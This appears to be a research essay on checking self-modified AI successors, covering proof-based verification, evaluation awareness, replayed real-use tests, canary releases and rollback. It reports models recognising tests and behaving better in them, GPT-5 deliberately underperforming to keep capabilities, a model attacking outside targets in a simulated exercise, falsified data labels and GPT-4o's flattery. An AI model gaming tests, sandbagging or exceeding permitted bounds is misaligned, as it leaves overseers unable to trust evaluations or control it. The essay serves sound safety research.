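The incumbent can choose which successor to build, so it does not have to judge arbitrary programs. Jacob Steinhardt made this point in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a 2013 LessWrong post. He imagined a program that may replace its routine for choosing actions if it can verify that, from some time on, the new routine always gets more utility than the old one. Whether this condition holds is probably undecidable for arbitrary pairs of routines, but the program can look for a new routine that makes the proof easy.

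One way is to divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces. The program then draws an arrow from one piece to another if some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The arrows *over-approximate* the real transitions, meaning that they include all of them and perhaps some that can't happen. Since there are finitely many pieces, a computer can follow all the arrows and see where they lead.

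Suppose the planner being changed manages an account. The balance can be any whole number, and the safety property is that it never falls below zero. The new planner spends at most 50 at a time, and only if the balance is at least 100. Otherwise it waits for income.

| Piece | Balance | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 or more | High, low |
| Low | 0 to 99 | Low, high |
| Overdrawn | Below 0 | Any piece |

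The planner can't take a high balance below 50, and it spends nothing when the balance is low. No arrow leads from high or low to overdrawn, so an account that starts at zero or above stays at zero or above. The proof covers infinitely many balances and any length of time.

A second planner spends 20 whenever the balance is above zero, and all income arrives in multiples of 20. If the account starts at 80, its balance is always a multiple of 20 and never falls below zero. But the low piece also contains a balance of 10, from which this planner would overdraw the account. The table therefore needs an arrow from low to overdrawn, and the planner fails the check even though it is safe. The proof would succeed if the incumbent instead divided the balances into multiples of 20 and the rest. The incumbent could also require the planner to confirm that the balance is at least 20 before spending,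 which would make the proof easy even if nothing were known about the income.

Steinhardt accepted that this approach excludes changes that are safe but not provably safe. He did not consider this very restrictive, because such techniques had worked extremely well on fairly complex systems. Fallenstein agreed that undecidability was not the real difficulty. Proofs of undecidability use contrived programs, such as one that determines whether it meets the criterion and then does the opposite, and an incumbent has no reason to build one.

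Another participant thought Steinhardt had dismissed the problem too quickly. Arguments like Gödel's rule out some of the guarantees one would want even for a program that only searches for proofs, and most interesting ways of reasoning are harder to analyse than that. This objection matters most for the judge change, because a judge has to reason about other programs to be useful, whereas an incumbent can easily keep an account planner simple.

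### Machines that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting AI to systems that are certain to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle someone could check the output for every one.

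The copy in Lu's construction halts on every input, yet no algorithm can decide for all such programs whether they ever answer 1. To make this decidable, the inputs must also have a maximum length. A single limit on running time for all inputs achieves this, because the program can then read only a limited part of each input.

Melo and colleagues point out that an agent can lose the guarantee by calling a network in a loop, because the loop may run forever even though each call halts. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also stress that a system that always halts may still be unsafe, so a decidable question can have an unwelcome answer.

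Checking every case is rarely practical. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases to around 2⁸⁰, rather than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of a million bits of memory. Even 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ cases, which would take 38 million years for a computer that checked a billion a second, or 38 years for a million such computers. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has far more cases than this, with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. Melo and colleagues add that establishing a property of one computer in this way takes a much larger computer, which is a problem for an AI system whose successor is larger than itself.

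Gumbau Mezquita objects that even if each finite machine can be checked, no algorithm can certify a property across all finite machines. This is a good objection to a single certificate for all future hardware, but an incumbent deciding whether to hand over needs to check only one successor on one machine.

A cleverer check can treat many inputs together, but it has limits too. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists several worst-case results. Verifying even simple properties of ordinary networks whose units output zero for negative inputs is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them. The results are worse for transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that, for some classes of transformer, it is undecidable whether there is an input that makes the transformer give a certain verdict.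 The question becomes decidable if the arithmetic uses a fixed number of digits, though answering it may take a lot of computation.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer in which each attention step picks out exactly one position in the text. They prove that deciding whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with their size. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can check a very long count. They construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10 that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Such a transformer differs from one that rejects everything, but nobody could run a test long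 enough to show the difference.

No user could ever type that input either, so the difference would not matter in practice. Worst-case results rule out a general procedure that is always fast but, as Großmann acknowledges, they do not imply that every restricted system is hard to check.

Melo and colleagues prefer two methods that take less work than exhaustive checking. One is a filter like the one above, which replaces each unacceptable output with a harmless one. The other is to build systems only from parts proven to have the safety property, joined in ways that preserve it. A finite set of parts can still produce infinitely many such systems.

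### What accepting only checkable successors costs

For the sorting change, the incumbent loses almost nothing by rejecting versions that are hard to verify. Merge sort has a simple structure, and if one fast version is hard to verify, the incumbent can write another.

For the planner change, the difficulty of verification depends on the safety property. If the only requirement is to stay within a budget, a small verified filter can block any overspending, however complicated the planner behind it is. The certificate then covers only the budget, and the quality of the plans has to be judged by other means. If the property concerns the planner's reasoning itself, the whole planner has to be checkable, which may make it much larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that a finite automaton, a simple machine that is easy to compare with others of its kind, may have to be doubly exponentially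 larger than a transformer that does the same job. They suggest looking for restricted transformers that cannot encode such huge counts, which might be easier to verify. Nobody knows how much ability transformers would lose under that restriction.

Changing the judge has the biggest drawback. A judge that accepts only successors it can check will reject every good design it can't check, and the system will also miss any checkable design it could have reached only through one of those rejected designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive showed that useful lines of development can pass through versions a strict rule would reject, though an incumbent can still study those versions in a sandbox.

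Requiring proof is currently most restrictive for neural networks. The tools for proving networks equivalent can't yet handle large language models, so an incumbent that required a proof about the network itself would have to refuse nearly all retraining, including retraining meant to repair a known fault. Refusing a change leaves the current version running, so it is no safer than that version.

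## Whether a copy behaves in a test as it will in use

Since an incumbent can't yet prove how a retrained language model will behave, it has to run a modified copy and predict from what it observes. The prediction is reliable only if the test resembles real use in everything that affects the behaviour. A sorting routine returns the same list whoever is asking and whatever the list is for, so a tester can ignore both. But a language model's answer may depend on anything in its input, including signs that the task isn't real.

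### What a clean test is worth

Suppose one proposed change in ten makes the copy delete files it should keep. Among 1,000 copies, 100 then have the fault and 900 do not. A test that exposes 90 per cent of the faulty copies lets 10 of them through, along with the 900 good ones. A copy that passes therefore has a 10 in 910 chance of being faulty, or about 1 per cent. If the test exposes only 30 per cent, 70 faulty copies get through, and the chance is 70 in 970, or about 7 per cent. In general, if p is the chance of a fault before the test and d is the share of faulty copies that the test exposes, the chance of a fault after a clean test is

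p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Repeating a test can't expose faults that its conditions never trigger. If every run had a separate 30 per cent chance of exposing a faulty copy, ten clean runs would reduce the chance of a fault to 0.3 per cent. But suppose 30 of the 100 faulty copies delete files during ordinary work, and the other 70 do so only when a deadline is close. If none of the test tasks has a deadline, those 70 pass every run, and the chance of a fault is still 7 per cent after a million clean runs. The rule of three has the same limitation, since it bounds the failure rate only under the conditions of the trials. Changing the conditions helps more. If the incumbent added tasks with deadlines, and these exposed even half of the remaining 70, the chance of a fault would fall to 3.7 per cent.

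Nobody knows d in advance for a real fault. Testers can estimate it by planting faults, but only for the kinds they think to plant. For other kinds, they have to work out how the test differs from real use and whether the difference could matter.

### Where tests and real work differ

AI companies publish a *system card*, a report on a new model's tests, with most major releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which another AI model set up situations, usually played the user, and probed for bad behaviour. It also lists the audit's limitations. Most sessions were in English, so the audit could underestimate a fault that appears more readily in other languages. The situations also did not match the mix found in real use, because Anthropic chose them to concentrate on revealing or dangerous cases. The scores are therefore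 useful mainly for comparing one model with another, not for predicting how often something will go wrong.

Real work can also last much longer than a test. A user may need many turns to talk a model into something harmful. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which can change how the model acts. Anthropic imitated such summaries in its tests but had limited coverage of long runs. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and concluded that tests should match real runs in length as well as in kind.

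A system also handles many more sessions in use than in testing. A fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions has a 4 per cent chance of appearing in an audit of 4,100 sessions, but would appear about ten times in a million sessions of real use. A model could in principle exploit this difference, though Anthropic found no model that could do so without being given a method.

If a successor keeps learning after the test, the tester has examined only its starting point. For example, if the new planner learns from which plans people approve, it might find after some months that they approve plans faster when the plans leave out the risks. The incumbent could first let a copy learn from simulated approvals, but what the copy learns will depend on how closely the simulated people resemble the real ones. Treating each substantial piece of learning as a new change and testing again would be safer,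 although this uses up more of the error budget.

Finally, a sandbox removes opportunities to misbehave. A copy with no access to money can't misspend it, and one that works alone can't conspire with other agents. In Anthropic's audit, the investigating model played any other agents, which may not reproduce how real ones interact. Testers can offer simulated opportunities instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model hard security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though no real system was within reach. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

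The model often considered that the targets might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behavior. The results would be alarming if the model took the targets to be real, but they are much weaker evidence about real use if it attacked only targets it knew to be fake. However, in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted bounds, so believing that an environment is simulated can do harm in use as well as distort a test.

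### How often models recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured it by showing models 746 records of AI work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *EvalDetectBench* extends, had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

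Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and look for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did the same when it had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo 54,218 past internal coding tasks. Anthropic instead uses an AI investigator that translates a model's internal activity into words. It counts only cases where recognising the test seems to have affected a substantive choice, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

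| Model | Test | Share of runs with recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's repeat of past coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's repeat of past coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audit, internal activity | 32% |
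| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audit, internal activity | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audit, internal activity | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audit, internal activity | 43% |

The three methods measure different things, so only figures from the same test are comparable. In each test, the newest model was the one that most often recognised that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

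A model's written answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models. In all six, a simple measurement of internal activity separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 94 per cent of the models' answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the internal measurement barely predicted which answers would. OpenAI and Anthropic also report signs that their newest models would be harder to monitor, so the absence of such comments is even weaker evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

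### What recognition does to behaviour

If a faulty copy behaves well whenever it recognises a test, recognition reduces d in the Bayesian model. Repeating the test would still help if recognition varied at random between runs. But if the copy recognises the test by an unrealistic feature, every run has that feature, and the copy will keep passing.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment for the same reason. An incumbent system that compared only the two rates would see a large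 improvement, which might not carry over to use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by an outside tester (peralice, 2026), measures this more directly. The task offered a tempting shortcut that the model wasn't supposed to take. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so the figures are tentative. But they suggest that a change between two versions can alter how a model responds to being tested, as well as how it behaves in general. A differential test that uses only obvious tests would not distinguish between these two effects.

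Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Each decision concerned a warning, restriction or obstacle the model met during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was right and lowered them if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps also most often stated a wrong purpose for the test in their reasoning.

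This may explain the large effect of peralice's sentence, which told the model what the benchmark measured. It also fits OpenAI and Apollo's observation that a model can correctly infer that a test concerns its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.1's internal activity include some cases in which the model registered a test and behaved well, and others in which it registered a fake environment and took an unauthorised action anyway.

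A model may also fail a test on purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in a test to avoid having capabilities removed. An incumbent therefore can't correct for copies recognising a test by assuming that every copy is somewhat worse than it looks, because some will be better and the incumbent would wrongly reject them. This is why cheema criticises the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports how often recognising a test affects a choice but gives little information on whether the choices get better or worse, or by how much.

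### Tests made from real work

The obvious way to make a test resemble real use is to give copies work that someone really wanted done. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for this. Testers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and let the new model answer instead. They count the bad answers to forecast how the model will behave, then count again in real use after release. OpenAI can then measure how far off the forecasts were, so it doesn't have to assume that the test resembles real use.

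The company tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5, tracking 20 kinds of bad behaviour. For one version, it recorded its predictions before release. Across all the versions, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst predictions were off by a factor of around 10. The method would also have revealed a new fault before release, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 per cent for real conversations and far below the nearly 100 per cent for standard test tasks.

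An agent's work is harder to replay, because its commands would change live systems. OpenAI has another language model invent the results of each command. To test how convincing these were, it showed a judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent after the simulating model gained access to the original files, past command results and some read-only connections, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure for Astra was 42.6 per cent.

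In the replay of coding tasks, 34 of Astra's runs contained serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra also recognised the replay more often, so it might have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious cases than Sol. This is good evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, though the models might have recognised some tests without saying so.

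Replay has limits that more computing won't remove. Records of past use won't contain the new kinds of work that people bring to a more capable successor. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Replay also usually covers a single answer, although in early experiments OpenAI found that simulating more turns of a conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Outside examiners can't see private records, and using public conversations instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though the forecasts were still useful.

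Past failures are another source of realistic tests. OpenAI turned the incidents with its long-running model into new evaluations, and found that as the model's results on them improved, its behaviour in use became safer too. Anthropic starts some audit sessions from records of real internal work, but does this sparingly, partly because a record written by one model looks unusual to the next. Only deployment itself, as in a canary release, matches real use exactly, and mistakes there have real consequences.

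### Reading the copy's internal states

Researchers who can find the internal activity that goes with recognising a test can also suppress it and see what the model does. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Hobbhahn also reported that adding recognition reduced covert harmful behaviour.

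An incumbent with access to a copy's internals could do the same, and treat a large rise in misbehaviour as a reason to refuse the change. A small rise would be less informative, because the incumbent may have suppressed the wrong pattern or only part of the right one. Strong interference also damages the model. Under some settings, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied returned empty answers, which contain no misbehaviour. Retraining may also have changed what the pattern means.

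### Making tests impossible to recognise

A copy with no way to tell a test from real use would behave the same way in both. But if it can tell them apart even slightly, tests can miss rare failures. Suppose the best possible guesser, shown one task at a time from an even mix of the two, would be right 51 per cent of the time. The rate of any behaviour could then differ between test and use by up to 2 percentage points, so a copy could delete files in 2 per cent of its real tasks and in none of its test tasks. Even when a judge does no better than chance, as in OpenAI's comparison, a more capable copy might notice something the judge missed.

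Small traces of which model wrote a record can be hard to remove. Li and colleagues found that models judged records written by Claude models to be more like real use than records written by GPT or Gemini models. Replacing up to the last nine messages with a different model's writing did not remove the effect. This should matter more to a company replacing one model with another than to an incumbent testing a slightly changed copy on its own past work, because the incumbent and its copy write alike.

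However, a modified copy starts with the incumbent's memory, so if the incumbent planned the test, the copy may remember the plan. Outside testers don't have this problem. To avoid it, the incumbent would have to keep its plans somewhere that isn't copied, or let someone else choose the tasks.

Another suggestion is to leave facts about particular tests, training environments and oversight methods out of the text that models learn from. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues that this is feasible and would make it less useful for a model to reason about its graders, but acknowledges that the case rests mostly on intuition and needs experiments. Heidari and colleagues provide some support for looking at this early stage of training, because in the two models whose training they could follow, the internal difference between tests and conversations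 existed before the models were trained to act as assistants. But the tests in that study were mostly recognisable from their style, and filtering out descriptions of tests would not stop a model from recognising a question written in the style of an exam.

One could also make real use look like a test. A model that always suspects it is being tested can't use that suspicion to tell tests from real use. This would help if it made the model careful everywhere, but not if it made the model treat real files as fake.

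### Growing an AI inside a simulation

The most ambitious proposal is to give the AI no experience of the real world until it has passed its tests. The philosopher David Chalmers described this in a 2009 talk, and a later paper discusses the broader prospect of machines designing ever more intelligent machines (Chalmers, in *The Singularity*). Researchers would create the AI in a simulated world, give it no outside input and no clue that the world was simulated, and proceed slowly. Chalmers later conceded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape such a world almost certainly would.

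A participant in a LessWrong discussion had independently proposed a similar idea, in which populations of AI agents grow up in simulated societies, perhaps with only the knowledge of ancient Greece, and researchers observe whether they become altruistic. The participant argued that these agents would find it much harder to recognise a simulation than agents raised in our world, and that a million of them with 2,000-year-old knowledge would not be very dangerous. Researchers would be testing the agents' design, meaning the initial program and how it learns, and would then use approved designs in the real world.

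Another participant favoured such tests but did not think they would be enough. The same initial program might grow into a well-behaved AI in the sandbox and a dangerous one in the real world, because it would learn from different experiences. The proposer replied that the tests should cover a great variety of worlds, and that a design that learned to care about the values of many kinds of agents should also care about people's values. The critic doubted that anything so simple would work, because even a simple mechanical puppet can give people a strong impression of being alive, and an AI that set out to help every apparent agent might devote itself to puppets. The critic also asked whether the simulated worlds would contain real people, since the test could put them at risk, but an AI tested without them would meet its first human only after release.

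A third participant thought the gap between testing and use would be wider for more intelligent systems. A self-driving car trained in a simulator where other cars never react to it may be bad at negotiating for space on a real road, but it will still drive roughly as it learned to. A more intelligent system will notice what the simulation left out, learn from it, and perhaps do things that were impossible in the test.

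An incumbent that changes only its planner avoids part of this objection, because it can hand over to an exact duplicate of the copy it tested. This doesn't help when the incumbent changes how the system learns, because the tested copy may have learned well from the test, while the successor will go on to learn from something else.

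## Gradual release, fallback and rollback

No test reproduces real use exactly, but the incumbent can let a copy do a small part of the real work and keep doing the rest itself. If the copy does well, its share grows until it has replaced the incumbent. Otherwise, the incumbent takes the work back. Engineers call this a *canary release*, after the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds first.

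### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the procedure for ordinary software. For an incumbent and a modified copy, it has five steps:

1. Send a small share of requests, such as 1 per cent, to the copy.
2. Choose a *control group*, a comparable set of requests that the incumbent handles at the same time.
3. Choose a few signs of trouble to measure, such as crashes, failed requests and slow answers, and decide how much worse than the control group the copy may do on each.
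4. Wait until the copy has handled enough requests, of enough different kinds, to be representative.
5. If the copy stays within the limits, give it a larger share and repeat. Otherwise return its work to the incumbent and investigate.

The control group has to run at the same time because people use a service differently on Mondays than on Saturdays, and a before-and-after comparison would mix that difference with the effect of the change. The tester also has to measure the two versions separately. If a copy with 5 per cent of the requests fails on a fifth of them, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to overlook. Even then, the groups may affect each other. A bad answer from the copy can change the user's next request, which may go to the incumbent and make it look worse too. Google therefore recommends also checking both versions against a fixed standard.

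*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that evaluates such trials at Google, hundreds of thousands a day. The service only observes each trial and returns a verdict of pass or fail. A separate tool releases the change, requests the verdict, and acts on it. In a self-modifying AI, the same separation would stop a successor from evaluating its own trial.

The service learns which differences are normal for each program, so that it does not keep raising the same false alarm. But if someone keeps retrying a release that has a dangerous anomaly, the service eventually treats the anomaly as normal. An AI that proposes changes all day could retry far more persistently than a person. Some of Google's engineers also ignored a failing verdict and released broken software. Even so, Davidovič and Beyer think the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages.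 Chamley, of Google Cloud, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

### What a canary can detect

Suppose a system handles 10 million requests a day and the copy mishandles one request in 100,000. If the copy receives 1 per cent of the requests, it handles 100,000 a day. The chance that it makes at least one error in a day is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Over three days the chance is about 95 per cent, consistent with the rule of three.

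| Copy's share of the work | Errors a day | Time for a 95% chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 30 days |
| 1% | 1 | 3 days |
| 10% | 10 | 7 hours |
| 100% | 100 | 43 minutes |

Whatever share of requests the copy handles, a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault takes enough requests for about three errors on average. A small share therefore doesn't reveal the fault with fewer errors, but it does limit how many follow the first one. If people need a day to notice and confirm the first error, the copy makes about one more in the meantime at a share of 1 per cent, but about 100 more if it has already replaced the incumbent.

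One error by the copy is enough evidence that it is worse only if the incumbent never makes that kind of error. If the incumbent mishandles one request in 100,000 and the copy mishandles two, a tester who sends the copy 100,000 requests a day has to distinguish an average of two errors a day from one. That takes about two weeks if the test is to have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Very rare faults would take too long to detect this way. A fault in one request in 100 million would appear about every ten days after full release, but a canary receiving 1 per cent of requests would have to run for eight years to have a 95 per cent chance of showing it.

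A canary release therefore protects people only under four conditions:

- The harm is frequent enough to occur during the trial.
- It appears quickly, before the copy's share grows.
- Whoever is watching can see it.
- It is reversible, so that withdrawing the copy leaves no serious damage.

The sorting change meets all four, since a list in the wrong order is easy to spot and sort again. The planner change may fail the second. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one piece of work takes to finish, but a plan for the coming year may take a year to go wrong. Google's calculations of how little harm a small canary does also leave out incidents such as data leaks, where even one failure may be too many.

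A judge that rules on one proposal a day and gets one in 100 wrong would need 300 days for a 95 per cent chance of making at least one error. The harm would appear even later, in the successors it had wrongly approved. The incumbent could instead use a method that Google calls *teeing*, in which the new version receives a copy of every request and the system discards its answers. The new judge would rule on every proposal, but only the old judge's verdicts would take effect. This removes the danger during the trial, but nobody learns how successors approved only by the new judge would have turned out.

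### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A trial with real users can still miss harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and that people seemed to like the new version in a small trial, which was in effect a canary release. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

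Such trials measure, among other things, how often users give an answer a thumbs up, and people tend to like agreeable answers. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards. The trial therefore partly measured something the model had been trained to obtain, which made a good result much weaker evidence. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together, which testing them separately would not have revealed.

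The harm was also slow to appear. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on a Thursday, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too flattering. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo anything people had done on the flattering model's advice, and according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Stopping the release at 1 per cent of users would have exposed far fewer people, but to detect the flattery OpenAI would still have had to look at something other than the figures it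 had wrongly relied on.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the expert testers. OpenAI has since promised to block a release if it seems wrong to the testers, even when the test and trial results look good. This will probably catch some bad updates, but it will also block some good ones, because an unfamiliar improvement can seem wrong to testers too.

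### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs inside the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it 78 minutes later, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). The update still caused disruption around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

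CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update's attack-detection rules, which could refer to 21 inputs, and the program, which supplied only 20. Every earlier rule of this type had accepted any value for the 21st input, including those in the 12 automated test cases, the stress test and several successful updates over the preceding months, so the program had never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A separate validator had approved the update because it was written to expect 21 inputs from the program.

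Months of successful use gave no evidence about the 21st value, because nothing had used it. A build-time check comparing the number of values expected with the number supplied would have revealed the mismatch without running the program, and CrowdStrike added such a check within days.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, beginning with its own machines and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind (CrowdStrike, 2024). But the company treated detection rules as data and did not release them in stages. An AI system could have the same gap, because new instructions, stored memories and tool settings can change its behaviour as much as new code can. A gradual release has to cover them too.

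A canary release would have worked well against this fault, which crashed machines quickly and visibly. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent, about 85,000 devices would have crashed in the same 78 minutes, and fewer if it had reacted sooner. Reversing the damage was harder, because machines that kept crashing could not stay online to receive the correction. According to GeekWire, the repair was to start each machine in safe mode, a minimal form of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the company's installations were online again. CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages and pauses after each stage to watch the results.

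### When a trusted version stops being safe

CrowdStrike had a good version to return to, but an incumbent that has changed itself many times may be unable to tell which of its earlier versions are still good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that need permission to act. Each series begins with a correct program. In each round, a language model proposes two revisions, usually to make the program run more efficiently, and the system tests them and chooses what to run next. An independent record of every action shows whether a program acted without permission or failed to do permitted work, so a program can't pass by refusing everything.

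In one example, the original program checks its permission before every action, which takes 12 units. A revision stores the result and then checks only whether its permission's version number has changed, which takes one unit. It passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which let a manager lend a permission to an assistant. Revoking the manager's permission also ends the assistant's, but doesn't change the version number of the assistant's permission, so the revised program keeps acting without permission. The original program remains correct because it repeats the full check every time. The earlier test results no longer apply, even though neither program has changed.

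Zhang and colleagues ran 48 such histories using parts of two self-improving systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine with its archive of earlier versions. After eight rounds they introduced a new kind of permission rule and tests for it. When the system selected from its archive by the old scores, it kept unsafe programs in 22 of the 48 histories and was still selecting the same ones after 100 rounds, although all 22 archives contained a correct program. In one, a program from round 3 stayed in first place because of its old score, although it now scored zero and the archive also held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13.

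Re-testing the archived programs and updating their scores fixed this immediately. The system in that example switched to the program from round 13 before the language model had written anything new. The researchers then continued all 48 histories to round 60, and every one ended with a program that passed the original tests. But on independently written tests with new combinations of events, three of the 48 programs still acted without permission, compared with 25 under the old scores, and two failed in other ways. One of the three stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated that number, so the program treated its outdated answer for request B as current. The original tests had not mixed requests in this way.

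The outcome also depends on which programs the system re-tests. In another 72 histories, re-testing only the program that the language model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs running at the end. Re-testing the program that would run left none running that failed the original tests. An incumbent can therefore keep an unsafe version in its archive to edit later, provided it never runs that version.

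Many systems keep the incumbent when every proposal fails, which is a mistake if the incumbent has failed too. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs with known faults and had two language models try to repair each one. In 14 of these attempts, both proposed repairs failed. In all 14, keeping the incumbent left the fault running, while falling back to the original program ended it. In a longer set of runs, programs acted without permission in 346 rounds after full testing had begun. Each time, the tests had rejected the incumbent and both proposals, and the system had run the same faulty code again. One language model, Qwen3 Coder, accounted for all but one of these rounds. The Statistical Gödel Machine has a similar gap, because it never tests whether the incumbent is still acceptable.

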